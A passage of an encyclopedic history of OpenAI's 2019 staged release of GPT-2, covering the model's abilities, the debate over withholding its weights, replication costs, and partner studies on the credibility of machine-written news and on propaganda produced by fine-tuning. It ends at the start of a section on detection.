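# The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, who copied it, and why the practice was dropped

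## What GPT-2 was and how AI research was shared before it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which word comes next. OpenAI, an AI research organisation in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It published the model in four steps over nine months, smallest version first, a practice soon called staged release. A few research groups and companies held back models of their own that year. By 2020 developers had mostly dropped the practice, and either sold access to their large models or published them outright. People still cite GPT-2 in arguments over whether AI developers should publish what they build, and whether restraint by one developer affects the others.

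### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. During training it does this at each position in a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that the right word becomes more probable. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. To write, the finished model picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and starts again. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each one given everything before it:

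p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It can use at most the previous 1,024 tokens as context.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, that a large enough model trained this way would begin to translate and answer questions without being explicitly taught to, because ordinary web pages contain examples of these tasks. For instance, an article might quote a French saying and then give the English, and a model has to learn a little French to predict such pages well.

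The team therefore wanted text that was varied but readable. Common Crawl, an existing archive of the web, was large, but too many of its pages were gibberish. So the researchers relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages. They collected the pages behind outbound Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users, about 45 million links. They then removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, which many standard tests draw on. That left slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which they named WebText.

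They trained four models on it, and in the paper they called only the largest GPT-2. OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters, so older articles list the two smallest versions as 117M and 345M (M for million), while later ones list them as 124M and 355M. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, uses the corrected figures. The last column below gives each version's score on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use the wider context of a passage to predict its final word. People get more than 95% right.

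| Size as first reported | Corrected size | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 46.0% |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 55.5% |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 60.1% |
| 1,542M | 1,558M (about 1.5 billion) | 48 | 63.2% |

### What it could and could not do in 2019

The largest version set new records on seven of eight standard tests of word prediction without training on their material. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous best of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. On a test of answering questions about a given passage, it scored 55 on a scale where people score 89, and matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 worked examples.

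GPT-2 did poorly on other tasks. Radford and colleagues prompted it to summarise news stories by adding "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after each article, and the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly with no text to consult, while the better systems of the day, which could look things up, managed 30 to 50%. It wrongly named California as the largest American state by area, with 59% confidence. The researchers judged that, for practical purposes, its performance on tasks it had not been trained for was still far from usable.

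GPT-2 drew attention for its prose. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could stay coherent for a page or more and would adopt the style and subject of whatever opening a user typed. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the attempts gave a reasonable result. On technical or obscure ones it did much worse. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also tried fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it could write a review for a given star rating and product category.

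GPT-2 was fluent and steerable but unreliable about facts, which is an odd profile for a supposedly dangerous program. Someone who wants to fill a website with fake reviews has little need for accuracy, so the weak test scores are limited evidence of how much harm the model could do. They do make it harder to see GPT-2 as a wider danger.

### What a developer can publish

"Releasing a model" can mean several things, which developers combine in different ways. A paper describes how a team built the model and how well it performs. The code may cover only how to run the model, or also how to train it. The training data helps others rebuild the model and examine what went into it. Sample outputs show what the model writes but don't let anyone run it. The weights are the model's trained parameter values, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A developer can instead keep the weights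 on its own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send in text and get the model's continuation back.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a spectrum of disclosure, from a vague account of an achievement, through an outline of the method, to a trained model with source code and tutorials. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reach the same capability, which slows down both criminals and legitimate researchers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but unable to produce it themselves. A paper without code or tools is of little use to the least skilled, though it often prompts others to write the missing tools.

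Nobody can take back a paper, a dataset or a model's weights once other people have copies, but with weights the expensive part is already done. Someone who has only the paper must gather the data, write the training code and pay for the computing to replicate the model, while someone who has the weights needs only a machine that can run them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, compared six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and found that downloadable models were better for outside research but hard to track once released. Users can also weaken or switch off any safety controls that come with them. If the developer later learns that the model does more harm than expected, it can publish a warning or stop offering the file, but existing copies will still work.

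Gated release, in which the developer gives weights only to applicants it approves, is a partial remedy. It limits access, but Solaiman considered it unreliable as a technical safeguard because researchers pass files to colleagues and the developer cannot monitor them all. Even a short delay can fail. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

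An API avoids most of this because the operator can see who is using the model and for what, limit the number of requests, and cut off abusive customers. But outside researchers see much less of the model, and a few companies decide who may use it and on what terms. The protection is also incomplete, since a determined user can sometimes reconstruct a good part of a model from its answers alone.

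### The habit of openness

In early 2018 machine-learning researchers routinely published nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the field's norms strongly encouraged openness, and that a large share of new work appeared online, often with source code. When researchers held something back, it was usually for commercial or academic reasons, to keep a rival from reaching the next result first. Even when they published a program, many groups left out the settings that made it work well.

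OpenAI followed the custom with its first GPT, announcing it in June 2018 and publishing the trained model. It did so because training had taken a month on eight graphics processors, and OpenAI wrote that this had to happen only once, since everyone else could start from the finished model. The training text was a few thousand books, about 5 GB.

Google did the same in November with BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, announced the release of the code and several trained models. They promised that anyone could use these to build a first-rate question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips, or in a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. In later lecture slides, Devlin counted the release among the reasons for BERT's success, and mentioned the thorough instructions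 and the support that users received in the first months. Researchers at the University of Washington and Facebook soon trained an improved version, RoBERTa.

Radford and colleagues reported that the smallest of OpenAI's four new models was the same size as the first GPT, and the second smallest was the same size as the largest BERT. Only the two largest were therefore bigger than the models developers had already released. The comparison with BERT is imperfect because BERT was trained to fill gaps in text, which makes it poorly suited to writing whole articles. The first GPT is a closer match, although the new models were trained on far more text.

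### Precedents for caution

The most familiar example of delaying publication came from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Practitioners call this coordinated disclosure or, in an older term, responsible disclosure. OpenAI borrowed the older term in February 2019, when it called its partial release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

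Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison with software carries over. Disclosure works for software because a fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw entirely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Attackers might well find the same flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to stop using master-key locks. Machine-written text looks more like the locks than the software, because no single company can stop readers from being fooled by fake news, and delaying a release by some months does not lead to a patch.

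The same two authors discussed a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. They thought researchers should set it aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. This is sound enough as ethical advice, but it does not tell a developer what to do when it expects the rest of the field to decide otherwise, and OpenAI was in that position.

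Within AI, the fullest discussion before GPT-2 was the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons, and gave imitating a particular person's voice as an example of work that might be too risky to publish in full. They suggested several arrangements for further study, including risk assessment before publication, as in parts of biology, and sharing sensitive work only among trusted organisations. Another, which they called central access licensing, would let people use a capability on a provider's servers, under terms that forbid abuse and with limits on speed, while the underlying code stayed private. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in essentially this way two years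 later, through an API.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" did not expect limits on sharing code to prevent misuse on their own, since some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it. It also warned companies against citing misuse when their real motive was competition, which critics later accused OpenAI of doing. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write the paper, were among the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement a year later, so the decision of February 2019 was less improvised than it looked from outside.

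In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also said that it published most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The passage does not specify what would be too dangerous to publish or who would decide, and it applies only to OpenAI.

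### Main events, February 2019 to April 2026

The 2019 entries mostly follow the timelines that Solaiman and colleagues and OpenAI published that year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only the 124M version |
| May 2019 | OpenAI publishes the 355M version |
| May 2019 | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI present Grover, a generator of fake news, and hold back its larger versions |
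| June 2019 | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decides against publishing a replication of GPT-2 |
| June 2019 | OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association, begin work on publication norms |
| August 2019 | OpenAI publishes the 774M version; two students at Brown University publish their own replication of GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full 1.5-billion-parameter version |
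| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights |
| May 2021 | The Partnership on AI publishes its recommendations |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, publishes GPT-J with its weights |
| August 2022 | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| February 2023 | Meta gives the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and copies soon leak |
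| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its model R1 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |

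## February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full model and researchers object

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a blog post about GPT-2, a technical paper, a set of writing samples and the smallest of its four trained models, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the WebText dataset. Outsiders could read how OpenAI had built the full model, but could only run a version less than a tenth of its size. OpenAI released the small model under a standard open-source licence, with an added request to use it responsibly and label its output. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce the request.

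OpenAI explained that it was worried about malicious use and listed four kinds it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages (which trick people into handing over passwords or money). Each got one short line, and an equally short list covered benefits such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. OpenAI did not estimate how likely any of the misuses was. The closest the post came to a test was the generator of Amazon reviews.

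In the post, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish the result, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first, so that the field had more time for discussion. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months but set no date for publishing anything. The plan to release larger versions in stages appeared only in a May update.

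### Reasons inside OpenAI

Shevlane interviewed several OpenAI employees and gave them pseudonyms. One senior employee, "Cameron", recalled that staff experimented with GPT-2 throughout 2018, while it was in development, and that some people urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. The worry grew around the turn of the year, when Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop and found the model had become very good at it.

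Cameron also described the decision as partly symbolic. AI was advancing quickly, Cameron argued, and unless researchers started changing their publishing habits now, "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it mattered. OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before Google released similar models in the usual way, as Cameron expected it to. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a post about Transformer-XL, a similar kind of model, and named writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses.

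These are later recollections by people who had reason to present themselves as far-sighted. But the February post supports the part about publishing habits, since OpenAI wrote there that the field would eventually have to settle its publication norms in some areas. OpenAI was therefore arguing both that GPT-2 might be dangerous and that researchers needed practice in handling models that might be. Most of the dispute that followed was about the possible danger.

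### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines and appears in neither OpenAI's February post nor its May update. OpenAI had also emailed selected journalists under embargo, and the passages The Next Web quoted from that email match the post. Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, a short notice for programmers, attributed the version "Too Dangerous to Make Public" to Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar line an "overwrought headline" and quoted OpenAI's own wording alongside it.

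Headlines presented OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2's safety as a finding that the model was dangerous. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had not meant to give journalists that impression. OpenAI said it was not completely sure that GPT-2 was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web still gave OpenAI much of the blame because half of its email to reporters was about GPT-2 and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI models at all, so reporters could easily confuse the two.

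The misattribution was still circulating in April 2026, when surprisetalk, a user of the forum Hacker News, posted a Slate article from February 2019 under the title "OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release". One reply proposed compiling a list of OpenAI's past exaggerations, with GPT-2 at the top.

### The charge of hype

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, was among those who called the announcement fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". In the post, which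 Zeus News reproduced, he wrote that "the world promptly lost its mind" after a "puffy press release" for a language model trained on a large dataset.

The critics had a technical point, because GPT-2 used no new method and was mostly a larger version of the model OpenAI had published eight months earlier. One researcher whom Shevlane quotes wrote sarcastically that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had a perplexity of 17.5 on a test made of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.3 for the previous best model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

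Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered with a different test, LAMBADA, in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. LAMBADA measures how well a model keeps track of a whole passage, which matters more for faking an article than predicting Wikipedia does. Perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6, which looks enormous, but the share of correct answers rose only from 59% to 63%. Either side could pick a benchmark that supported its case.

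Zelikman was replying to Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, whose open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* was the fullest case against OpenAI published there. Zhang examined OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns. The model first mentions the animals' "distinctive horn" and then gives them four. It also implies that the discovery, which the opening presents as news, is two centuries old. Zhang suspected that the silly opening helped to hide the nonsense that followed, and judged that no sample OpenAI had shown was good enough for direct misuse. He later corrected part of the letter after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang acknowledged that the right ones came much closer to the published stories.

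Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, was more impressed. Lowe (2019) recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that in late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single plausible sentence. He noted that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts it took to get each selected one, which was more than most papers offered. He still wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried.

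Zelikman's best argument was about the danger of astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. Someone had flooded the American telecoms regulator with fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality, but they were easy to detect because they followed almost identical templates. A language model could write thousands of short comments that were all different. Zhang's criticism of the unicorn story hardly applies to these, because a two-line comment has little room to contradict itself.

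Zhang also argued more generally that dangerous technologies are either destructive, like nuclear weapons, which society has to restrict, or deceptive, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later let anyone do the same, and society coped fairly well because everyone had heard of it. Zelikman doubted that the same would happen with text, because people online mostly use pictures to support what they write. If they stopped trusting the writing, they would have to give something up, such as anonymity or open discussion with strangers.

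Even if Zhang was right about deception, his argument supports publicity more than releasing the weights. The coverage that Chollet and Lipton resented taught millions of people in February 2019 that a computer could write a passable news story. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, supplied part of what Zhang's argument lacked in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He thought that people who could not try the tools themselves would never really understand what the tools could and could not do.

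Later events favoured the sceptics on the danger of GPT-2 itself. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 375* in 2024 that all four misuses OpenAI had listed had come about, but mostly much later and with far better models. They had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use had been cheap filler published to make money, which was not on OpenAI's list. He also thought that OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its claims.

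### Journalists before academics

Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the full model working while no researcher he knew of had. He wrote that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also complained that OpenAI had let a small number of journalists use the full model, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Academics who might have corrected those headlines had only the small model, so EFF argued that nobody outside OpenAI could say how advanced or frightening the full one was. EFF also objected that a bulleted list was no substitute for a rigorous risk assessment, and that independent researchers could not do one without the model either.

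OpenAI did consult some academics. In the February post, it thanked Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, the law professor Ryan Calo, and others for comments on drafts. But reading a draft is not the same as testing the model, and a reporter with a demonstration could test it more than most researchers in the field could. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said in a panel discussion soon afterwards that they had considered giving access to vetted researchers, which OpenAI began to do that spring.

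One could make this complaint and still support withholding the weights. Zelikman, who defended OpenAI, wanted it to share the model under contract with some non-profit institutions for specific research. One researcher in Shevlane's collection of tweets thought OpenAI had been right to hold the model back but had explained itself badly, and to the wrong audience. OpenAI could have met most of EFF's complaint by briefing a dozen university groups before it briefed the press.

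EFF was harsher about the phrase "responsible disclosure". It rejected the comparison with software flaws because nobody could issue a fix, much the same reason Shevlane and Dafoe gave, and added that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. EFF thought that secrecy would not reduce the risk, however long it lasted, because powerful institutions would meanwhile build their own versions and the public would understand less.

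### What other researchers lost

Researchers usually check a surprising result by running the model. Here they could check only the smallest version's scores and had to trust OpenAI about the other three. Zhang granted that OpenAI's reputation was good enough for people to believe this result, but pointed out that it had earned that reputation by publishing its earlier work. A less honest laboratory could make a false claim and cite safety as its reason for withholding the evidence.

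Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, told the same panel that OpenAI's approach was counterproductive, because it hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the model. Students in poorly funded departments could not train their own GPT-2, as a large company could, and had to wait for OpenAI to release it. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, in a comment that Zelikman quoted, said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built new applications or companies on GPT-2, though he still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly.

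EFF and Zhang both worried most about the precedent. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code to themselves, and the norm of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. If a respected non-profit could withhold a model for safety reasons, others could do the same with worse motives. Lawfare reported that critics suggested OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI".

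Lowe answered that companies were already making such decisions in private. One researcher had praised DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for not making a similar fuss over WaveNet, its program for producing very realistic speech. DeepMind's first announcement of WaveNet had not mentioned ethics, and Lowe did not see why saying nothing was more responsible. Some companies had teams that reviewed research before release, but nobody outside knew what standards they applied. OpenAI seemed to him the only industrial laboratory that considered the question in public.

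### Whether a delay could protect anyone

The most practical objection was that OpenAI had already published its method. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Anandkumar said the blog post and the paper gave enough guidance to do so.

The day after the announcement, Howard estimated the cost of training a model like GPT-2. It had about ten times as many parameters as the first GPT, which was trained on eight graphics processors, so he assumed it would need eighty for a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost roughly $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000, and wait ten months. Howard also observed that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing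 that it can work at all, which OpenAI had just done publicly.

Howard concluded that withholding the weights would delay others by at least a couple of months and shut out anyone who could not spend about $100,000. He welcomed the delay because he did not want AI researchers to normalise the equivalent of "zero-day" attacks, which exploit security flaws that defenders have had no time to prepare for. But he expected the worst abuse to come from foreign governments trying to sway elections, and they could easily afford it. Those who could not were mostly small organisations, including some that might have used the model to detect and answer propaganda. Howard ended by writing that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, and that both outcomes sounded bad to him.

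Zelikman conceded almost all of this. He expected a copy to appear online within a few months, and he saw that the governments and corporations with the most to gain were also the best able to build their own. He still thought the interval gave lawmakers a chance to respond.

OpenAI had claimed little more than that, so the ease of copying does not refute its post, but it does limit what the decision could achieve. A delay of some months protects people only if somebody uses the time to prepare, and in February OpenAI had no programme for that beyond an email address and an invitation to talk. Zhang conceded that a short delay might be wise for an especially risky deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date if it believed GPT-2 was one. Zelikman did not believe that the law and the field could catch up during a fixed delay. He would have accepted one otherwise, but thought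 an open-ended refusal would put more pressure on legislators.

### The case for practising early

Neither Lowe nor Zelikman based his defence on GPT-2 being a serious threat. Lowe was unsure whether the model deserved such caution, but he worried that researchers would eventually build something that people could badly misuse, and he asked whether they should wait until then to decide how to handle it. He proposed a workshop at a large conference and a safety checklist for authors to complete before publishing. He also wanted the discussion to be public, whereas OpenAI had only offered an email address. Zelikman wrote that the field should have these arguments over "lower-consequence examples", so that it would have expectations and guidelines ready for harder ones.

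If OpenAI withheld the full model as practice, many of the objections do not count against the decision. The four-horned unicorns and the small gain in perplexity suggest that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, which makes it a good model to practise on, because a mistaken decision would do little damage. The practice is useful even if the model is easy to copy, because a developer learns something about how others react to a withheld model when they rebuild it.

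The precedent is a more serious problem for this view. EFF and Zhang thought the habit of withholding was itself harmful, and practising it would reinforce it. To them, a weak model was a particularly bad place to start, because withholding one would show companies that they could close their work by citing a few imagined misuses. EFF also thought that no single organisation could judge the ethics of its own research objectively, and wanted researchers from universities and companies to agree on a process before anyone withheld their work. OpenAI hoped to change the habits of a whole field, but it made the decision largely by itself and briefed reporters before it told most researchers in that field.

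Lowe thought the suspicion of hype should not matter, because the questions deserved an answer even if greed or publicity had been OpenAI's main motive. They did, but the suspicion still matters because a norm of caution depends on researchers believing the next developer that gives a warning. Shevlane points out that even an honest developer has to justify holding a model back by saying it can do something new and risky, which other researchers hear as a claim to a scientific breakthrough. University researchers already felt that company laboratories took too much of the credit, so they were quick to hear the GPT-2 announcement that way.

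In 2024 Clark wrote that OpenAI had broken with a norm because of a future it imagined, and that others had built and published similar models partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it. Nobody can check this, since GPT-2 was an obvious model to copy anyway, and several of the people who copied it had their own reasons.

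## May to November 2019: how the staged release worked and what it found

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months, but in early May 2019 it published the second-smallest version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, and described this as the next step in a "staged release". By November it had published all four versions. In the months between, OpenAI and several outside research groups studied how convincing the model's text was and how easily people could detect or misuse it.

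### Four steps, and when they became a plan

The term "staged release" comes from OpenAI's May update and does not appear in the original February text. OpenAI wrote that the pauses between versions would let people study each model and discuss its effects before the next came out. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also dates the change to May and treats it as a revision of OpenAI's earlier position.

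| Date in 2019 | Version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | The paper, writing samples and code for generating text |
| Early May | 355M | About 2 million outputs from all four versions, a sample of WebText and a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774M | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5B | A detector that anyone could download |

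The date of the last step comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

OpenAI worked out the staged release as it went along, though later descriptions make the plan look older and firmer than it was. In November OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on the release, defined the method in 2023 as releasing a system in steps over a predetermined period. The GPT-2 release had no predetermined period. The May update gave no dates for the two larger versions, and in August OpenAI said only that it expected to publish the largest "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M version changed its mind.

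In May, OpenAI thought the 355M version was easier to misuse than the smallest one but much harder to misuse than the largest, which needed fewer attempts to produce coherent text. It had also considered how much human help the model needed, how many people wanted it for legitimate purposes, and how soon someone else would publish a similar one. OpenAI believed that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355M version. If so, withholding it offered little protection, whether or not it was dangerous.

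The outputs that came with the May release were probably more useful to researchers than the model itself. OpenAI published 250,000 texts generated by each of the four versions under each of two settings, along with 250,000 human-written documents from WebText for comparison. It also released reviews generated by a copy of the full model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Researchers who could not run the full model could now analyse half a million of its texts, none of them selected by hand. This partly answered the complaint from February that outsiders could not judge the full model, though they still could not choose the prompts or fine-tune the model themselves.

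### Sharing the full model with partners

The May update also introduced what OpenAI called partnership-based sharing. It would give the two unreleased versions to researchers in AI and security whose work might help society prepare for such models. In August it named four partners:

- Cornell University studied whether people believed disinformation written by the model.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, studied how extremists could use GPT-2.
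- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model on specialised text, and whether a detector built for one model worked on another.

OpenAI ran a gated release for partners alongside the staged one. It drew up a legal agreement that limited partners to non-commercial use, and published it as a template for other organisations that wanted to share unreleased models. The Cornell group worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

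A developer that chooses its own outside testers has a conflict of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, pointed out that testers in a staged release might appear to risk losing their early access if they published unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access. There is little sign that OpenAI's partners held back, since Cornell and Middlebury both reported results that made GPT-2 look more dangerous. But the testing was not fully independent, because Miles Brundage of OpenAI became a co-author of the Cornell study. The November announcement credits findings to Cornell and Middlebury, but its results on detection and bias came from OpenAI's own staff. The work on bias consisted of informal tests for gender, race and religion, which OpenAI described as incomplete.

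### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain imagined a propaganda campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes their first survey. They had GPT-2 continue the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* report about the United States seizing a North Korean cargo ship. They did this 20 times and picked the three continuations that seemed most convincing. About 500 people then read the real opening, followed by either one of these three or the rest of the real article.

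Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible. For the three machine-written texts, the figure ranged from 58% to 72%. OpenAI quoted the 72% in August and mentioned that it came from one group of readers. MIT Technology Review then reported that readers "on average" took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as Times articles. That overstates the result, because 72% was the highest of the three figures, and the researchers had already picked the texts out of 20. Every reader had also just read two paragraphs by a professional journalist, which must have made the rest easier to believe.

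On the other hand, readers overlooked some obvious mistakes. The study's *Appendix* (2020) says that the researchers filtered out texts with such errors. Its examples are a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist, and a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, when it is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name. Yet both passages appear in the texts that the appendix reproduces as the ones people read, and more than half the readers of each text found it credible.

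Kreps and McCain ran the first survey with the 355M version, which anyone could download by then, so they needed a partnership only to test the larger versions. During the summer they repeated the survey with hand-picked texts from the 774M and 1.5B versions. They published the full results with Brundage in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), concluding that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's articles from human ones. Readers found texts from the two larger versions about as credible as the Times article, and in one case more so.

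Hand-picking articles is realistic, since a propagandist would do it too, but it hides one of the main advantages of a larger model. If the 355M version produces one usable article in seven and the 1.5B version one in two, readers may rate the best articles from each almost equally, even though the larger model saves its user a lot of work. So in October the researchers stopped selecting and, working with OpenAI, generated 300 stories with each of the three versions. A short program removed advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences, but rejected no stories. About 200 people per version each read and rated a different story.

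The average scores that OpenAI announced in November appear to come from this survey. Out of 10, readers gave the 355M version 6.07 for credibility, the 774M version 6.72 and the 1.5B version 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the 1.5B version was only marginally more convincing than the 774M version it had already published, which made it more inclined to release the larger one. In the statistical tests in the appendix, the 355M version's ratings differed clearly from those of both larger versions, but the researchers could not distinguish the 774M and 1.5B versions from each other (p = 0.956, which means that if the two were equally credible, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 96% of the time). With 200 readers for each version, the survey could have missed a small difference. It also included no genuine articles, so it doesn't show how close a score of 6.91 comes to real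 journalism.

The survey ran on 16 and 17 October, less than three weeks before the final release. It found the largest rise in credibility between the 355M and 774M versions, and OpenAI had already released the 774M version in August. In the post announcing that release, OpenAI wrote that the research on credibility made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In August it had considered how credible the text was, but by November it was considering how much more credible the next version would make it. A developer that cannot withdraw earlier versions is right to consider the increase, but if it considers only that, it can approve a series of small steps whose combined effect it would have refused at the start.

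In a further experiment, the Cornell group used the 1.5B version to write stories about immigration from openings by the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. Kreps and colleagues reported that people tended to believe the stories that suited their politics, but that none of the stories changed their views on immigration. They first posted the paper in February 2020, too late to influence the release. Kreps and McCain were still worried. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a commentary for Brookings, they argued that Russian propagandists in 2016 had wanted to harden existing opinions rather than change them, and that a flood of false articles might make citizens stop listening. A survey that measures opinion after a single article would miss both effects. Kreps and McCain approved of OpenAI's decision to delay the full model.

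### Propaganda by fine-tuning

The Middlebury researchers tested a more specialised kind of misuse by fine-tuning GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. They found that the resulting models could write new propaganda for each ideology. A fine-tuned model already has the movement's vocabulary and themes, whereas without fine-tuning a user has to steer the model with a prompt and discard whatever goes off the subject.

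This shows that such misuse was possible, but not that it was likely or effective. The experiment did not measure whether the texts would recruit anyone, and extremist movements had plenty of human writers. Of all the findings, though, this one bears most directly on the decision to publish weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model this way in private. The University of Texas project was also relevant, since OpenAI's early results suggested that fine-tuning made the output harder to detect.

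### Detecting machine-written text

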